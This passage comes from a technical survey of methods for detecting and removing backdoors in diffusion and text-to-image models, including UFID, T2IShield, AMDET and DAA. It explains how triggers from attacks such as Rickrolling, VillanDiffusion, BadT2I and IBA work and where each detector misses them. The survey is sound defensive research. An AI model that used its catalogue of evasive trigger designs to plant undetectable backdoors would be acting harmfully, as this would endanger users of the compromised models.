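Once a detector has a candidate trigger, it can examine either the trigger itself or the pictures the trigger produces. Elijah examines the pictures, on the assumption that they will be nearly identical. Mo and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when TrojDiff's target is a whole class, such as horses.

TERD measures how far the trigger moves the noise from its clean average, without examining the pictures. If the spread of the noise stays the same, the KL divergence at a pixel is r²/2, where r is the shift at that pixel, so a trigger that adds 0.8 there contributes 0.32. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the average divergence over all pixels. A small patch hardly changes the average but raises the variance, because a few pixels stand out. In a clean model, the search ends near zero, so the average and variance are both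 low. TERD made no mistakes in Mo and colleagues' tests, which included 100 clean and 120 backdoored models. It did worse when they made the triggers very faint, but faint triggers also damaged the models' ordinary pictures.

Diff-Cleanse, a detector by Jiang and colleagues, still compares pictures but uses a looser measure of similarity. It searches for any trigger that makes the model's output less varied, rather than using the shift in the noise predictions. An image encoder turns each generated picture into a vector, and the loss falls as the vectors become more alike. Two different horses have similar vectors even though their pixels don't match.

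Some noise patterns also make clean models produce almost the same picture every time, which complicates this search. Those pictures are usually a single flat colour or meaningless noise, so Diff-Cleanse adds a penalty based on entropy, which is low for a flat colour and high for random noise. The penalty raised accuracy for the three attacks from between 51% and 75% to at least 97%.

Diff-Cleanse flags a model if the largest group of similar pictures makes up at least half of the output. In a test on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, it reached 100% accuracy on TrojDiff backdoors whose target was a whole class. A backdoor with several unrelated targets would be harder to detect. If it produced three different pictures equally often, the largest group would be only a third of the output, below the threshold, unless the search happened to find a trigger that favoured one of them.

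PureDiffusion uses both kinds of evidence. It flags a model if ordinary pictures differ from one another at least five times as much as pictures made with the recovered trigger, or if the trigger itself is far from clean noise. Truong and Le tested each check on two difficult kinds of backdoor:

| Backdoor | Caught by comparing pictures | Caught by examining the trigger | Caught by the combination |
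|---|---|---|---|
| Three different targets | 52.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Trigger close to Gaussian noise | 96.5% | 23.7% | 97.0% |

Each check catches most of what the other misses. Flagging a model when either check does can't produce fewer false alarms than using one check alone. Yet for the backdoors with three targets, Truong and Le report false alarms on 1.1% of clean models for the combination and 6.8% for the picture check. The thresholds or the models must have differed between the tests, so the gain from combining the checks is uncertain.

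The same study compared Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The backdoors used either simple triggers supplied with the attacks, such as boxes and a small stop sign, or complex triggers, such as warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table shows the share of backdoored models each detector caught.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
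| BadDiffusion | Simple | 89.1% | 96.2% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Complex | 25.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | Simple | 43.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Complex | 15.9% | 65.5% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Simple | 11.5% | 88.9% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Complex | 8.2% | 5.8% | 76.2% |

TERD came close to its published results on simple triggers but missed most of the BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion backdoors with complex ones. Its perfect score in Mo and colleagues' tests is therefore weak evidence that it can detect triggers of other shapes. PureDiffusion did far better and wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of clean models, compared with 13% to 53% for Elijah. However, Truong and Le, who designed PureDiffusion, also chose the complex triggers, and no other group has published a test of it on triggers they didn't choose.

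### Triggers outside the starting noise

Some diffusion models start from a picture as well as noise, for example to fill in the missing part of a damaged photograph. An attacker can put the trigger in the picture and leave the noise alone. DisDet then has nothing to detect, as Yu and colleagues point out. Their detector, DADet, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, looks for the trigger's effect at the very start of denoising.

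At any step, the noise prediction implies a guess at the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. Early on, √aₜ is small, so dividing by it magnifies any change in the prediction. In Yu and colleagues' example, √aₜ is about 0.19 at step 800 of 1,000, and a change in the predicted noise becomes about five times as large in the guess. The guess can therefore reveal the target long before the noisy picture itself does.

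DADet makes several such guesses from different starting noise, then measures how much they differ from the supplied photograph and how similar they are to one another. It multiplies the two measurements and flags the photograph if the product is above a threshold, which Yu and colleagues set from 500 clean photographs. The guesses are blurry but resemble the photograph if it is clean, whereas a trigger makes them all resemble the target. DADet needs only 2 of the 50 denoising steps.

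Yu and colleagues tested DADet on three attacks, including one with a nearly invisible trigger. Precision was at least 97% and recall at least 99% in every case. But the target was always one of two fixed pictures, a hat or a cat, which is ideal for both measurements. A backdoor that altered one detail of the repaired photograph would leave the guesses close to the original, and they didn't test DADet on that kind of backdoor.

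None of the detectors that examine the starting noise can find prompt triggers. A model with a prompt backdoor processes that noise normally, so Elijah and its successors would search it for a pattern that isn't there. If the backdoor is in the text encoder, as with Rickrolling and IBA, even the U-Net is clean. Truong and Le exclude such attacks from their study. Mo and colleagues exclude prompt triggers because they believe that cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the inputs easily stops them. They were too optimistic, at least about inspection, because a person reading the prompt would probably miss IBA's word-order trigger.

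## UFID: comparing images made from altered prompts

A trigger in the prompt does not alter the starting noise, but its effect may be visible in the finished images. Suppose a prompt for boats on a lake contains a trigger that produces a picture of Rick Astley. Adding "Kitchen Dish Washer" to the end of the prompt should change the picture to include a dishwasher. If the picture still shows Rick Astley, the readable words have little influence on it, and something else in the prompt is probably controlling it.

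This test relies on trigger dominance, the assumption that a trigger fixes the output regardless of the rest of the prompt. According to *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation*, earlier detectors for classifiers rely on the same assumption when they flag an input as probably containing a trigger because its predicted label stays the same after its harmless parts are changed. Unlike a trigger in a classifier, which controls the whole output by controlling the label, a trigger in an image generator may control only one part of the picture.

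UFID, which Guan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, applies the test to image generators. It makes a slightly weaker assumption, that triggered images resemble one another more than clean images do. They don't have to be identical, so UFID can also detect some backdoors whose target is a whole class, such as horses.

### From one input to a score

UFID makes several altered copies of each input, four by default. If the input is a prompt, it adds a phrase to the end of each copy, picked at random from a pool of unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man". The original words stay in place, so a trigger character, word or phrase survives. A word-order trigger like IBA's might not, because the added phrase changes the sentence structure. For a model whose only input is noise, UFID adds fresh Gaussian noise with a weight of 0.01, which is too faint to hide the trigger.

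The model then generates an image from the original and from each copy. UFID measures the similarity of each pair of images by the cosine between their CLIP vectors. It treats the images as a graph, a network in which every image is a point and the line between two images has their similarity as its weight. The suspicion score is the density of this graph, which Guan and colleagues define as

density = Σ S(m, n) / (k · (k − 1))

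where S(m, n) is the similarity of images m and n, k is the number of images in the graph, and the sum counts each pair once.

There are only k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the density can't exceed 0.5 even when all the images are identical. The software probably calculates the average similarity, which is twice the density. Guan and colleagues compare the density with a threshold that is itself an average similarity, and Wang and colleagues later ran UFID with a threshold of 0.776, which a density capped at 0.5 could never reach. Doubling every score doesn't change which prompts look most suspicious.

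With three images there are three similarities to add up:

| Images | Similarities | Density as defined | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Varied | 0.72, 0.66, 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

UFID would flag the prompt that gave nearly identical images and accept the other one, using average similarity as the score and a threshold of 0.776. Wang and colleagues used 15 variations of each prompt, which make 105 pairs. More pairs give a steadier average, but the defender has to generate 15 images to check one prompt. Guan and colleagues found that results were stable with about four variations.

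UFID sets its threshold by generating images from 20 clean inputs, computing each image's average similarity to the other 19, and taking the highest average. This is reasonable when the inputs are noise, but it could cause false alarms when they are prompts. The altered copies of one prompt share most of their words, so even without a trigger they may produce images that are more alike than the images from 20 different prompts used to set the threshold.

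The original tests were unlikely to reveal this problem because all the prompts in each test came from one narrow collection, either descriptions of faces or captions for Pokémon pictures. Wang and colleagues instead based their threshold on 3,000 clean prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion.

### The causal argument and its bound

Guan and colleagues justify UFID with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In clean generation, an arrow runs from the input to the image, so changing the input changes the image. A backdoor attack adds a confounder, or common cause, because it both puts the trigger in the input and makes the target appear in the image. This creates a second path between input and image. A small change to the input leaves the trigger and this path intact, so the target still appears.

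For this to hold, the change must not break the trigger, and the direct route must have little influence on triggered images. The second condition is the same as trigger dominance, so the causal graph doesn't independently support it. When a trigger only turns a dog into a cat, the direct route still determines everything else in the picture, such as the bed and the window.

For noise triggers, they also derive a lower bound on how much more varied clean images are than triggered ones. Suppose that adding noise multiplies the variance of the starting noise by ρ². Their lemma is that the spread of the generated images then shrinks by the same factor. Call the original spreads σ_c for clean images and σ_b for triggered ones. If σ_c is at least σ_b + ρ², dividing by ρ² gives

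σ_c/ρ² − σ_b/ρ² ≥ 1

The next step uses a standard result about random vectors. The average length of a Gaussian vector with N values and spread σ lies between σN/√(N + 1) and σ√N. Applying the lower limit to the distance between two clean images, and the upper limit to the distance between two triggered ones, shows that the clean distance is larger on average by at least

(N(σ′_c − σ′_b) − σ′_b) / √(N + 1)

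where σ′_c and σ′_b are the spreads after adding noise. With N = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10 pictures, and spreads of 2.5 and 0.5, the bound would be about 111.

The derivation needs three assumptions:

- Clean images and triggered images each follow a Gaussian distribution.
- The model still predicts the noise correctly when the starting noise is stronger than in training.
- Clean images are more varied than triggered ones to begin with, by at least ρ².

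The assumption about variety already contains most of the conclusion. Guan and colleagues set ρ² to 2, which turns an assumed gap of at least 2 into a gap of at least 1, so adding noise narrows the gap in their own theory. Real images can't meet the assumption if their pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, because neither the variance nor the standard deviation can then exceed 1. The theory also doesn't match the detector's settings, since noise with a weight of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 1.0001, not by 2. There is no corresponding proof for prompts, so the case for UFID depends on its experiments.

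### How well it worked in the original tests

Guan and colleagues tested noise triggers on small generators trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA faces. BadDiffusion's target was a picture of a hat. TrojDiff's was a picture of Mickey Mouse, a class of images the model already generates, or a class it doesn't (handwritten sevens). Each test compared 1,000 samples of clean noise with triggered versions. UFID's AUROC was between 96% and 100%, with precision of 90% to 97% and recall of 89% to 95%. TERD, which needs the model's weights, scored 100% throughout.

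Part of this success may come from the sampler. The usual sampler for these generators adds fresh noise at every denoising step, so clean images vary even when they start from the same noise. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, changing the starting noise by 1% might barely alter a clean image, and UFID could wrongly flag the image as triggered.

UFID's performance also depends on how it measures similarity between images. When TrojDiff's target was horses, UFID's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 98% with its usual encoder but 84% with structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns at matching positions. The score probably fell because the outlines of two horses rarely line up.

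For prompt triggers, the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four attacks. One of these, Personalization, makes an invented word produce a cat toy. The table shows UFID's AUROC for each collection of prompts.

| Attack | Target | Faces | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | One picture of a cat | 96% | 94% |
| Rickrolling | Drawings of a bird with blue eyes | 90% | 91% |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 87% | 87% |
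| Personalization | Cat toy | 82% | 81% |

UFID did best when the target was a single picture. Against Personalization, about a quarter of the prompts it flagged were clean, and it missed about a quarter of the triggered ones.

Against VillanDiffusion on the Pokémon captions, AUROC was 94% with CLIP as the encoder but only 64% with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Perhaps an encoder trained on photographs gives most Pokémon drawings similar vectors, which would make clean prompts look suspicious.

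Guan and colleagues also tested a noise backdoor designed to produce more varied images. As the variety increased, UFID's performance gradually declined, but the backdoor became much worse at producing its target.

### Targets that change only part of the image

BadT2I violates UFID's premise that a triggered prompt keeps producing similar images when words are added to it. For example, putting an invisible character in front of "motorbike parks under a tree" makes the model draw a bicycle. Adding "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer" leaves the bicycle in place but changes the scene around it as much as it would change the scene around a motorbike if the prompt were clean. A backdoor that inserts a patch affects similarity even less, because the patch may cover only one corner while the rest of the picture varies freely.

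Li and colleagues measured this while testing BlackMirror. The table shows UFID's average similarity score for clean and triggered prompts.

| Attack | Target | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Rickrolling | Cat for dog | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| Rickrolling | Black and white | 0.799 | 0.806 |
| BadT2I | Cat for dog | 0.748 | 0.757 |
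| BadT2I | Patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I | Black and white | 0.748 | 0.764 |

Rickrolling and BadT2I both replace a dog with a cat, but Rickrolling also discards nearly everything else in the prompt, so its pictures are all much alike. BadT2I keeps the rest of the scene, and the score rises by only 0.009. Measurements of neuron activity show the same difference. Ordinary words still clearly affect the network when a BadT2I or EvilEdit trigger is present.

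Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID can't reliably detect BadT2I, and propose adding a second score that uses CLIP to measure how poorly the image matches the prompt. An image of a bicycle should match a prompt for a motorbike less well than an image of a motorbike would. With 100 prompts for each kind of target, the combined score reached an AUROC of 94% for swapped objects, 90% for patches and 86% for styles.

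The 90% AUROC for patches is surprising. In the tests by Li and colleagues, BadT2I's patch barely changed CLIP's match score, and the similarity score in the table doesn't change much either. Neither change seems large enough to explain that AUROC, so this version of UFID needs an independent test.

### Using UFID without the model's weights

A customer of an online image service can run UFID on prompts without the company's help. The customer needs only permission to send extra prompts, about 20 clean prompts to set the threshold, and an image encoder, which anyone can download. The noise version is less useful to customers because they can't supply the starting noise.

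UFID doesn't depend on a particular network design, but it doesn't work on every model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it did no better than guessing, even when the Rickrolling attack replaced the entire prompt. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* attributes this to the model's sensitivity to changes in the prompt. If a few added words can weaken the trigger's effect on the image, triggered images will vary just as clean ones do.

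Clean prompts can also produce similar images. Adding a phrase to a request for a passport photo on a white background may not change the image much, because the request already specifies most of it. The scores for Li and colleagues' clean prompts averaged 0.817 on the VillanDiffusion model and 0.799 on the Rickrolling model, both above the threshold of 0.776 that Wang and colleagues used. The two groups used different prompts, so the scores may not be comparable, but they suggest that a threshold set on one collection of prompts could flag many clean prompts from another.

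Very long prompts could also cause false alarms. Stable Diffusion's text encoder processes at most 77 tokens, so it would drop a phrase added after that point, and all the copies would be identical. UFID could add the phrase at the start instead, but that would disable any trigger that works only there. The altered copies would then produce normal, varied images, and UFID would miss the backdoor.

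## T2IShield: attention maps that grow too alike

UFID must generate several images to judge one prompt, and Wang and colleagues timed a check at 47 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. T2IShield, published at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024, needs only one image because it measures what happens inside the network while the image forms. The defender therefore needs white-box access.

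T2IShield flags suspicious prompts by scoring their cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the image. It then searches the flagged prompts for the trigger and edits the model so that the trigger stops working.

### How a trigger takes over the other words' maps

*T2IShield* uses the prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach" as its main example. When the prompt is clean, each word's attention map follows its meaning, so the map for "beach" should be strongest in the background. When Rickrolling's trigger Ѵ (an old Cyrillic letter that looks like a V) or VillanDiffusion's trigger "latte" is added in front of the prompt, the maps of all the words take on much the same shape. *T2IShield* calls this the assimilation phenomenon and argues that it happens because a trigger can impose its own content only by suppressing the other words.

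A later paper from the same group, *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examines how this happens in the text encoder. The encoder uses self-attention, which works like cross-attention except that the prompt's tokens draw on one another. The paper compares 375 clean prompts with 375 triggered ones. Most of the attention went to the start marker in clean prompts but to the trigger in triggered ones. Each word's vector in a triggered prompt therefore consists largely of the trigger's values, which makes the vectors alike. Their average cosine similarity was typically around 0.8, well above the level in clean prompts.

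Concentrating attention on the start marker doesn't have the same effect. The paper's proof assumes that the start marker's values are small compared with the words' values, so the little attention the words receive still makes a difference. During backdoor training, attention to the trigger and the similarity of the vectors rose almost together, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

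The U-Net computes each token's key from its text vector, so similar text vectors lead to similar cross-attention maps. This explains the assimilation in Rickrolling, whose backdoor is in the text encoder. VillanDiffusion doesn't change the encoder, so the words' vectors should stay as distinct as usual, and any assimilation has to arise in the U-Net. This may be why the assimilation is less complete in VillanDiffusion. Its trigger makes the maps match in layout but leaves some words' maps stronger than others, while Rickrolling's trigger makes the other maps match its own in both layout and strength.

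Some backdoors cause no visible assimilation. Lin and colleagues saw clear assimilation with VillanDiffusion, but with EvilEdit they could still tell the words' attention maps apart. They suggest that replacing one object has little influence on the rest of the prompt. However, the map for "dog" lined up with a cat, so a finer test might use that mismatch.

### Measuring how far apart the maps are

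If all the maps are alike, each of them must be close to their mean. T2IShield's simpler test, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT), measures this directly. It averages each token's map over the 50 denoising steps and computes

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

where L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the average map of token i, and M̄ is the mean of all the maps. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm: square the number in every cell, add up the squares and take the square root. F is therefore the average distance between a token's map and the mean map. FTT flags a prompt if F is below 2.5.

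The table shows this calculation for two words with maps of only 2 by 2 cells. A slash separates the rows of each map. The two words' weights don't have to add up to 1, because other tokens receive the rest of the attention.

| Case | Map for "man" | Map for "beach" | Mean map | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.50 0.10 / 0.50 0.10 | 0.10 0.50 / 0.10 0.50 | 0.30 0.30 / 0.30 0.30 | 0.40 |
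| Same layout, similar strength | 0.42 0.12 / 0.12 0.12 | 0.38 0.08 / 0.08 0.08 | 0.40 0.10 / 0.10 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Same layout, different strength | 0.60 0.15 / 0.15 0.15 | 0.20 0.05 / 0.05 0.05 | 0.40 0.10 / 0.10 0.10 | 0.22 |

In the clean prompt, every cell differs from the mean by 0.2, so both distances are √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.40. The middle row resembles Rickrolling, and F is almost zero. The last row resembles VillanDiffusion. The man's map has the same layout as the beach's but is three times as strong, and the distance is √(0.2² + 3 × 0.05²) = 0.22, more than half the clean value.

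Larger maps give larger distances. Splitting each cell into 64 equal ones would produce maps of 16 by 16 cells, the size the group used in later work, and multiply every distance by eight. The three scores would become 3.2, 0.3 and 1.7. A threshold of 2.5 would still separate the clean prompt from the other two, but the one that resembles VillanDiffusion would be much closer to the threshold than the other.

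FTT's formula needs no training, but the designers chose its threshold by comparing scores for 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. The *T2IShield* code page's description of FTT as training-free is therefore true only of the formula.

### Measuring how the maps vary together

FTT reduces the differences between maps to a single number and loses their pattern. Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA), the other test in *T2IShield*, keeps more of it. CDA has four steps.

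1. CDA writes each token's map as a row of numbers. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to shorten each row to 20 numbers.
2. It computes the covariance matrix of these rows, C = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)ᵀ / (L − 1), where Sᵢ is the shortened row for token i, written as a column, and S̄ is the average. The diagonal of C shows how much each of the 20 numbers varies from token to token. The other entries show which numbers rise and fall together. C is always 20 by 20, so CDA can compare prompts of different lengths.
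3. It takes the matrix logarithm, log C = U · log(Λ) · Uᵀ. The matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues of C, which are the variances along independent directions, and U holds the directions themselves. Only the eigenvalues change: CDA replaces each with its logarithm.
4. It turns the result into one score by linear discriminant analysis. This method learns from labelled clean and triggered prompts. It looks for the weighted sum that pushes the averages of the two groups as far apart as possible, relative to the spread within each group.

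The logarithm is there because subtracting one covariance matrix from another can produce a negative variance, which is meaningless. A linear method can add and subtract the logarithms freely because they can take any value. The logarithm also turns ratios into differences, so a variance that doubles from 1 to 2 counts as much as one that doubles from 10 to 20.

CDA has an advantage over FTT when a backdoored prompt's maps share a layout but differ in strength. Almost all their variation then lies in one direction, which produces one large eigenvalue and many tiny ones. A clean prompt's maps vary in several directions. If the total variation is equal, FTT can give both prompts the same score, but CDA can still separate them.

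### Results against Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion

T2IShield tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts. The clean prompts came from DiffusionDB, and the triggered ones were made by adding or substituting triggers. FTT's threshold was chosen and CDA was trained using a separate set of the same size, with different triggers and targets.

The table's last column, which isn't in the paper, follows from the precision and recall if each attack's test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

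| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% | 8% |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% | 49% |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 3% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% | 23% |

F1 averaged 86.5% for FTT and 88.9% for CDA across the two attacks. CDA's lead comes entirely from VillanDiffusion, where it raised about half as many false alarms as FTT. CDA missed 14% of the triggered prompts against Rickrolling, while FTT missed 2%.

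Both tests caught at least 95% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts, but false alarms lowered their F1 scores. The paper attributes the lower scores to the uneven strength of the attack's maps, which makes triggered prompts look more like clean ones. That explains why the triggered prompts have higher F values than Rickrolling's, but not why FTT flagged more clean prompts, since it used the same threshold for both attacks. If the test sets for the two attacks had similar shares of clean prompts, the clean prompts must have produced more uniform maps on the VillanDiffusion models. This may be because the attack fine-tunes the model on captioned pictures of faces, which could alter its attention even without a trigger.

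A lower threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. When the designers set FTT's threshold from Rickrolling prompts alone, its precision on VillanDiffusion rose to 86.4%, but its recall fell to 71.0%.

CDA depends more than FTT on being trained on the attack it has to detect. When trained only on VillanDiffusion, CDA caught 67.6% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts, while FTT, with its threshold set from VillanDiffusion alone, caught 98.3%. The headline figure of 88.9% is for new triggers from two attacks already in CDA's training data, which is an easier task than detecting an unknown attack. Later studies found that both tests did much worse against some newer attacks, but disagree about how much worse.

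Results for individual triggers are also less certain than the size of the test suggests. The paper lists eight triggers, and nearly all their recall figures are whole percentages. That would be expected with 100 triggered prompts per trigger, but not with 375, the result of dividing 3,000 prompts evenly among eight triggers. Differences of a few percentage points between triggers therefore mean little.

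FTT and CDA add little time to image generation. On an RTX 3080 graphics card, FTT took 0.009 seconds and CDA took 0.036, compared with 14 seconds to generate the image. However, both tests average the attention maps over all 50 steps, so neither gives a result until the image is finished.

### Finding the trigger by halving the prompt

Once T2IShield has flagged a prompt, it tries to find the trigger by cutting the prompt in half. Only the half with the trigger should still produce the target.

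Suppose the flagged prompt is "latte blonde man with glasses near the beach", and the model has drawn the attacker's picture of a cat. T2IShield generates a new picture from the first half, "latte blonde man with", and measures its similarity to the original picture. If the similarity is above a threshold, it keeps that half and repeats the process with "latte blonde" and then "latte", for a total of three new pictures. If a first half doesn't match, T2IShield tries the second half, so each cut needs at most two pictures, or six in total for these eight words. If neither half matches, it treats the prompt as a false alarm.

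T2IShield tested this on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. The best F1 score was 86.4%, using CLIP to measure similarity and a threshold of 0.85. DINOv2, another image encoder, did worse at every threshold. Halving could also work as a detector on its own, but it took 39 seconds per prompt, so T2IShield uses it only on prompts that FTT or CDA has flagged.

Halving the prompt can also misidentify a harmless word as the trigger. If a clean prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower on a summer evening, "Eiffel" alone may produce a picture similar enough to the original to pass the threshold.

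Like UFID, the method relies on trigger dominance, so it works better on backdoors that produce a fixed image than on those that add a patch. If the backdoor turns a dog into a cat, the half of the prompt with the trigger may not mention a dog, so there would be nothing for the backdoor to change.

T2IShield's search for the trigger also assumes that, at every cut, one half of the prompt contains the whole trigger. The tests used single-token triggers. If the trigger is a sentence that works only as a whole, a cut through the middle leaves neither half able to produce the target, and T2IShield wrongly clears the prompt. The search also can't narrow IBA's word-order trigger down to a single token.

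*TokenScanner* (2026), a study of backdoored LoRA add-ons, found that most fragments of multi-token triggers could activate the backdoor by themselves. Repeatedly halving the prompt to find the trigger can therefore end on a fragment that works, without recovering the full trigger.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* tested how often T2IShield identified every token of the trigger. The 2026 study reports these rates:

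| Trigger | Attack | Whole trigger found |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character | Rickrolling | 89.2% |
| One invisible character | BadT2I | 86.8% |
| "cool car" | Backdoored LoRA | 81.3% |
| "I like this photo." | BadT2I | 73.8% |

Sentence triggers were the hardest to recover, as the method's assumptions suggest, but 73.8% is surprisingly high. With the original setting, halving returns only one token, so it can't recover a whole sentence. The test must have used a different trigger length or a modified method. A defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know what length to set.

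### Editing the trigger out of the model

T2IShield disables a trigger by concept editing, a family of methods that change what a model associates with a word, such as an artist's name. It edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. The word can stay in the prompt but should no longer change the picture.

T2IShield tested two existing methods on 16 triggers, using 100 prompts containing each trigger. ReFACT changes the text encoder, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the cross-attention weights in the U-Net. The table shows how often the target still appeared, and the CLIP similarity between the pictures and those from the same prompts without a trigger.

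| Model | Target appears | Similarity to clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 97% | 0.52 |
| After UCE | 20% | 0.53 |
| After ReFACT | 1% | 0.85 |

UCE's 20% averages very different results. It stopped all eight Rickrolling triggers completely, but "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko" still worked every time on the VillanDiffusion models. Even where UCE kept the target from appearing, it damaged the pictures, so the similarity hardly rose. The designers suggest that the meaningless tokens used as triggers are harder to edit in cross-attention than in the text encoder. ReFACT took 63 seconds per trigger, compared with 5 for UCE.

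ReFACT worked against both attacks, though similarity to clean pictures was about 0.90 for Rickrolling and 0.80 for VillanDiffusion. After editing, the VillanDiffusion models still have the backdoor in their LoRA add-on, but the text encoder no longer produces the vector that activates it.

The fall from 97% to 1% applies only when the defender has already found the trigger. If halving picks a harmless word instead, editing erases that word and leaves the backdoor in place. A model can also have several triggers, and a defender would have to find and edit each one. *T2IShield*, for example, put eight Rickrolling triggers into three models. *TokenScanner* found that tokens whose vectors are close to the trigger's can often activate a backdoor too, but *T2IShield* tested only the trigger that ReFACT had edited.

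### Searching a text encoder for assimilation

Halving and editing both start from a triggered prompt. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang and colleagues use assimilation to check a whole text encoder without a triggered prompt. Their detector, AMDET, inserts an artificial vector after the start marker, rather than trying out tokens, and gradually adjusts the vector's numbers, much as Elijah adjusts a candidate trigger in the starting noise.

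The search looks for a vector that makes all the tokens' output vectors alike and moves them away from both what the prompt normally produces and the output of a reference encoder that the defender trusts.

Such vectors also turned up in clean encoders. Wang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's official CLIP encoder that made Stable Diffusion produce nearly identical pictures from different prompts, although nobody had planted it. AMDET therefore also checks how the loss changes when it alters the vector slightly. The loss usually forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural one.

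AMDET averaged an F1 score of 89.9% on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders, and took five to six minutes per encoder. The triggers were 1 to 15 tokens long, and recall for CLIP encoders stayed above 90% across these lengths. But every trigger in the test replaced the meaning of the whole prompt with one fixed target, and assimilation is strongest in backdoors of this kind. AMDET also examines only the text encoder, so it can't find backdoors such as VillanDiffusion's or EvilEdit's, which leave the encoder clean.

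## Dynamic Attention Analysis: how attention changes during generation

T2IShield averages each token's attention map over all 50 denoising steps, which discards information about when attention changed. Suppose one cell of a map has weights of 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 over four steps, and the same cell for another prompt has 0.42, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.38. Both average 0.40, although attention falls sharply for the first prompt and hardly changes for the second.

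Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), which Wang and colleagues released in 2025, measures how attention changes during generation. The same four researchers had already designed T2IShield and the IBA attack. One version of DAA, called DAA-I, measures each token's attention map separately, while the other, DAA-S, treats the maps as connected parts of one system. DAA needs white-box access, but only for the first five or six denoising steps, so it can stop a suspicious prompt before the image is generated.

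### Why the end marker should change more slowly

DAA focuses on the end-of-text token, which the text encoder adds after the last word. In Stable Diffusion's original encoder, each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the end-of-text token is the first whose vector can reflect the whole prompt.

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end markers of pairs of prompts, such as "A blue bird" and "A brown chair", to test how much the markers influence the image. The objects in the pictures matched the prompt that the end marker came from, though the other words kept some influence. The study also found that the prompt acts mainly early in generation, when the overall shapes form.

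Wang and colleagues expect attention in a clean prompt to start on the end marker and shift to the important words as the picture develops. The end marker's map should then change faster than the average map. A trigger forces the model to reproduce a learned pattern, so attention should spread to the words more slowly. DAA therefore measures a relative rate of change:

relative rate = (change in the end marker's map) − (average change in the other tokens' maps)

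In a comparison of 1,500 triggered and 1,500 clean Rickrolling prompts, the relative change from step to step was smaller for the triggered ones. This supports the prediction, but not necessarily the explanation, which is presented as an intuition. The end marker does seem to be especially useful for detection. Across five attacks, the two versions of DAA averaged AUROCs of 86% and 88% with the end marker, 67% and 64% with the start marker, and 64% and 68% with an average over all tokens.

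### DAA-I: adding up the differences

DAA-I measures how much a map changes between two steps by the Frobenius norm, the same distance that T2IShield uses. The score is

DAA-I = Σ (‖change in end marker's map‖ − average of ‖change in each other map‖)

where the sum covers a short window of steps. Wang and colleagues start the window at step 3 and set its length to 2, which by their formula means adding up the changes at steps 3, 4 and 5. The table shows an invented example.

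| Prompt | Map | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | End marker | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Clean | Average of the others | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Triggered | End marker | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Triggered | Average of the others | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The clean prompt scores 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.10, and the triggered one scores −0.02 − 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.05. DAA-I flags a prompt if its score is 0.00048 or less. This threshold is so close to zero that the rule is nearly the same as flagging any prompt whose end marker's map changes less than the average map.

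The norm has no direction, so DAA-I can't distinguish attention leaving the end marker from attention moving towards it. Its score measures how fast attention changes, and a shift to the important words is only one possible cause of a high score.

### DAA-S: treating the maps as a connected system

Tokens compete for attention, so their maps don't change independently. DAA-S gives each token i a single number xᵢ, its state, and lets the states influence one another:

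dxᵢ/dt = γᵢ · xᵢ + c · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ − xᵢ)

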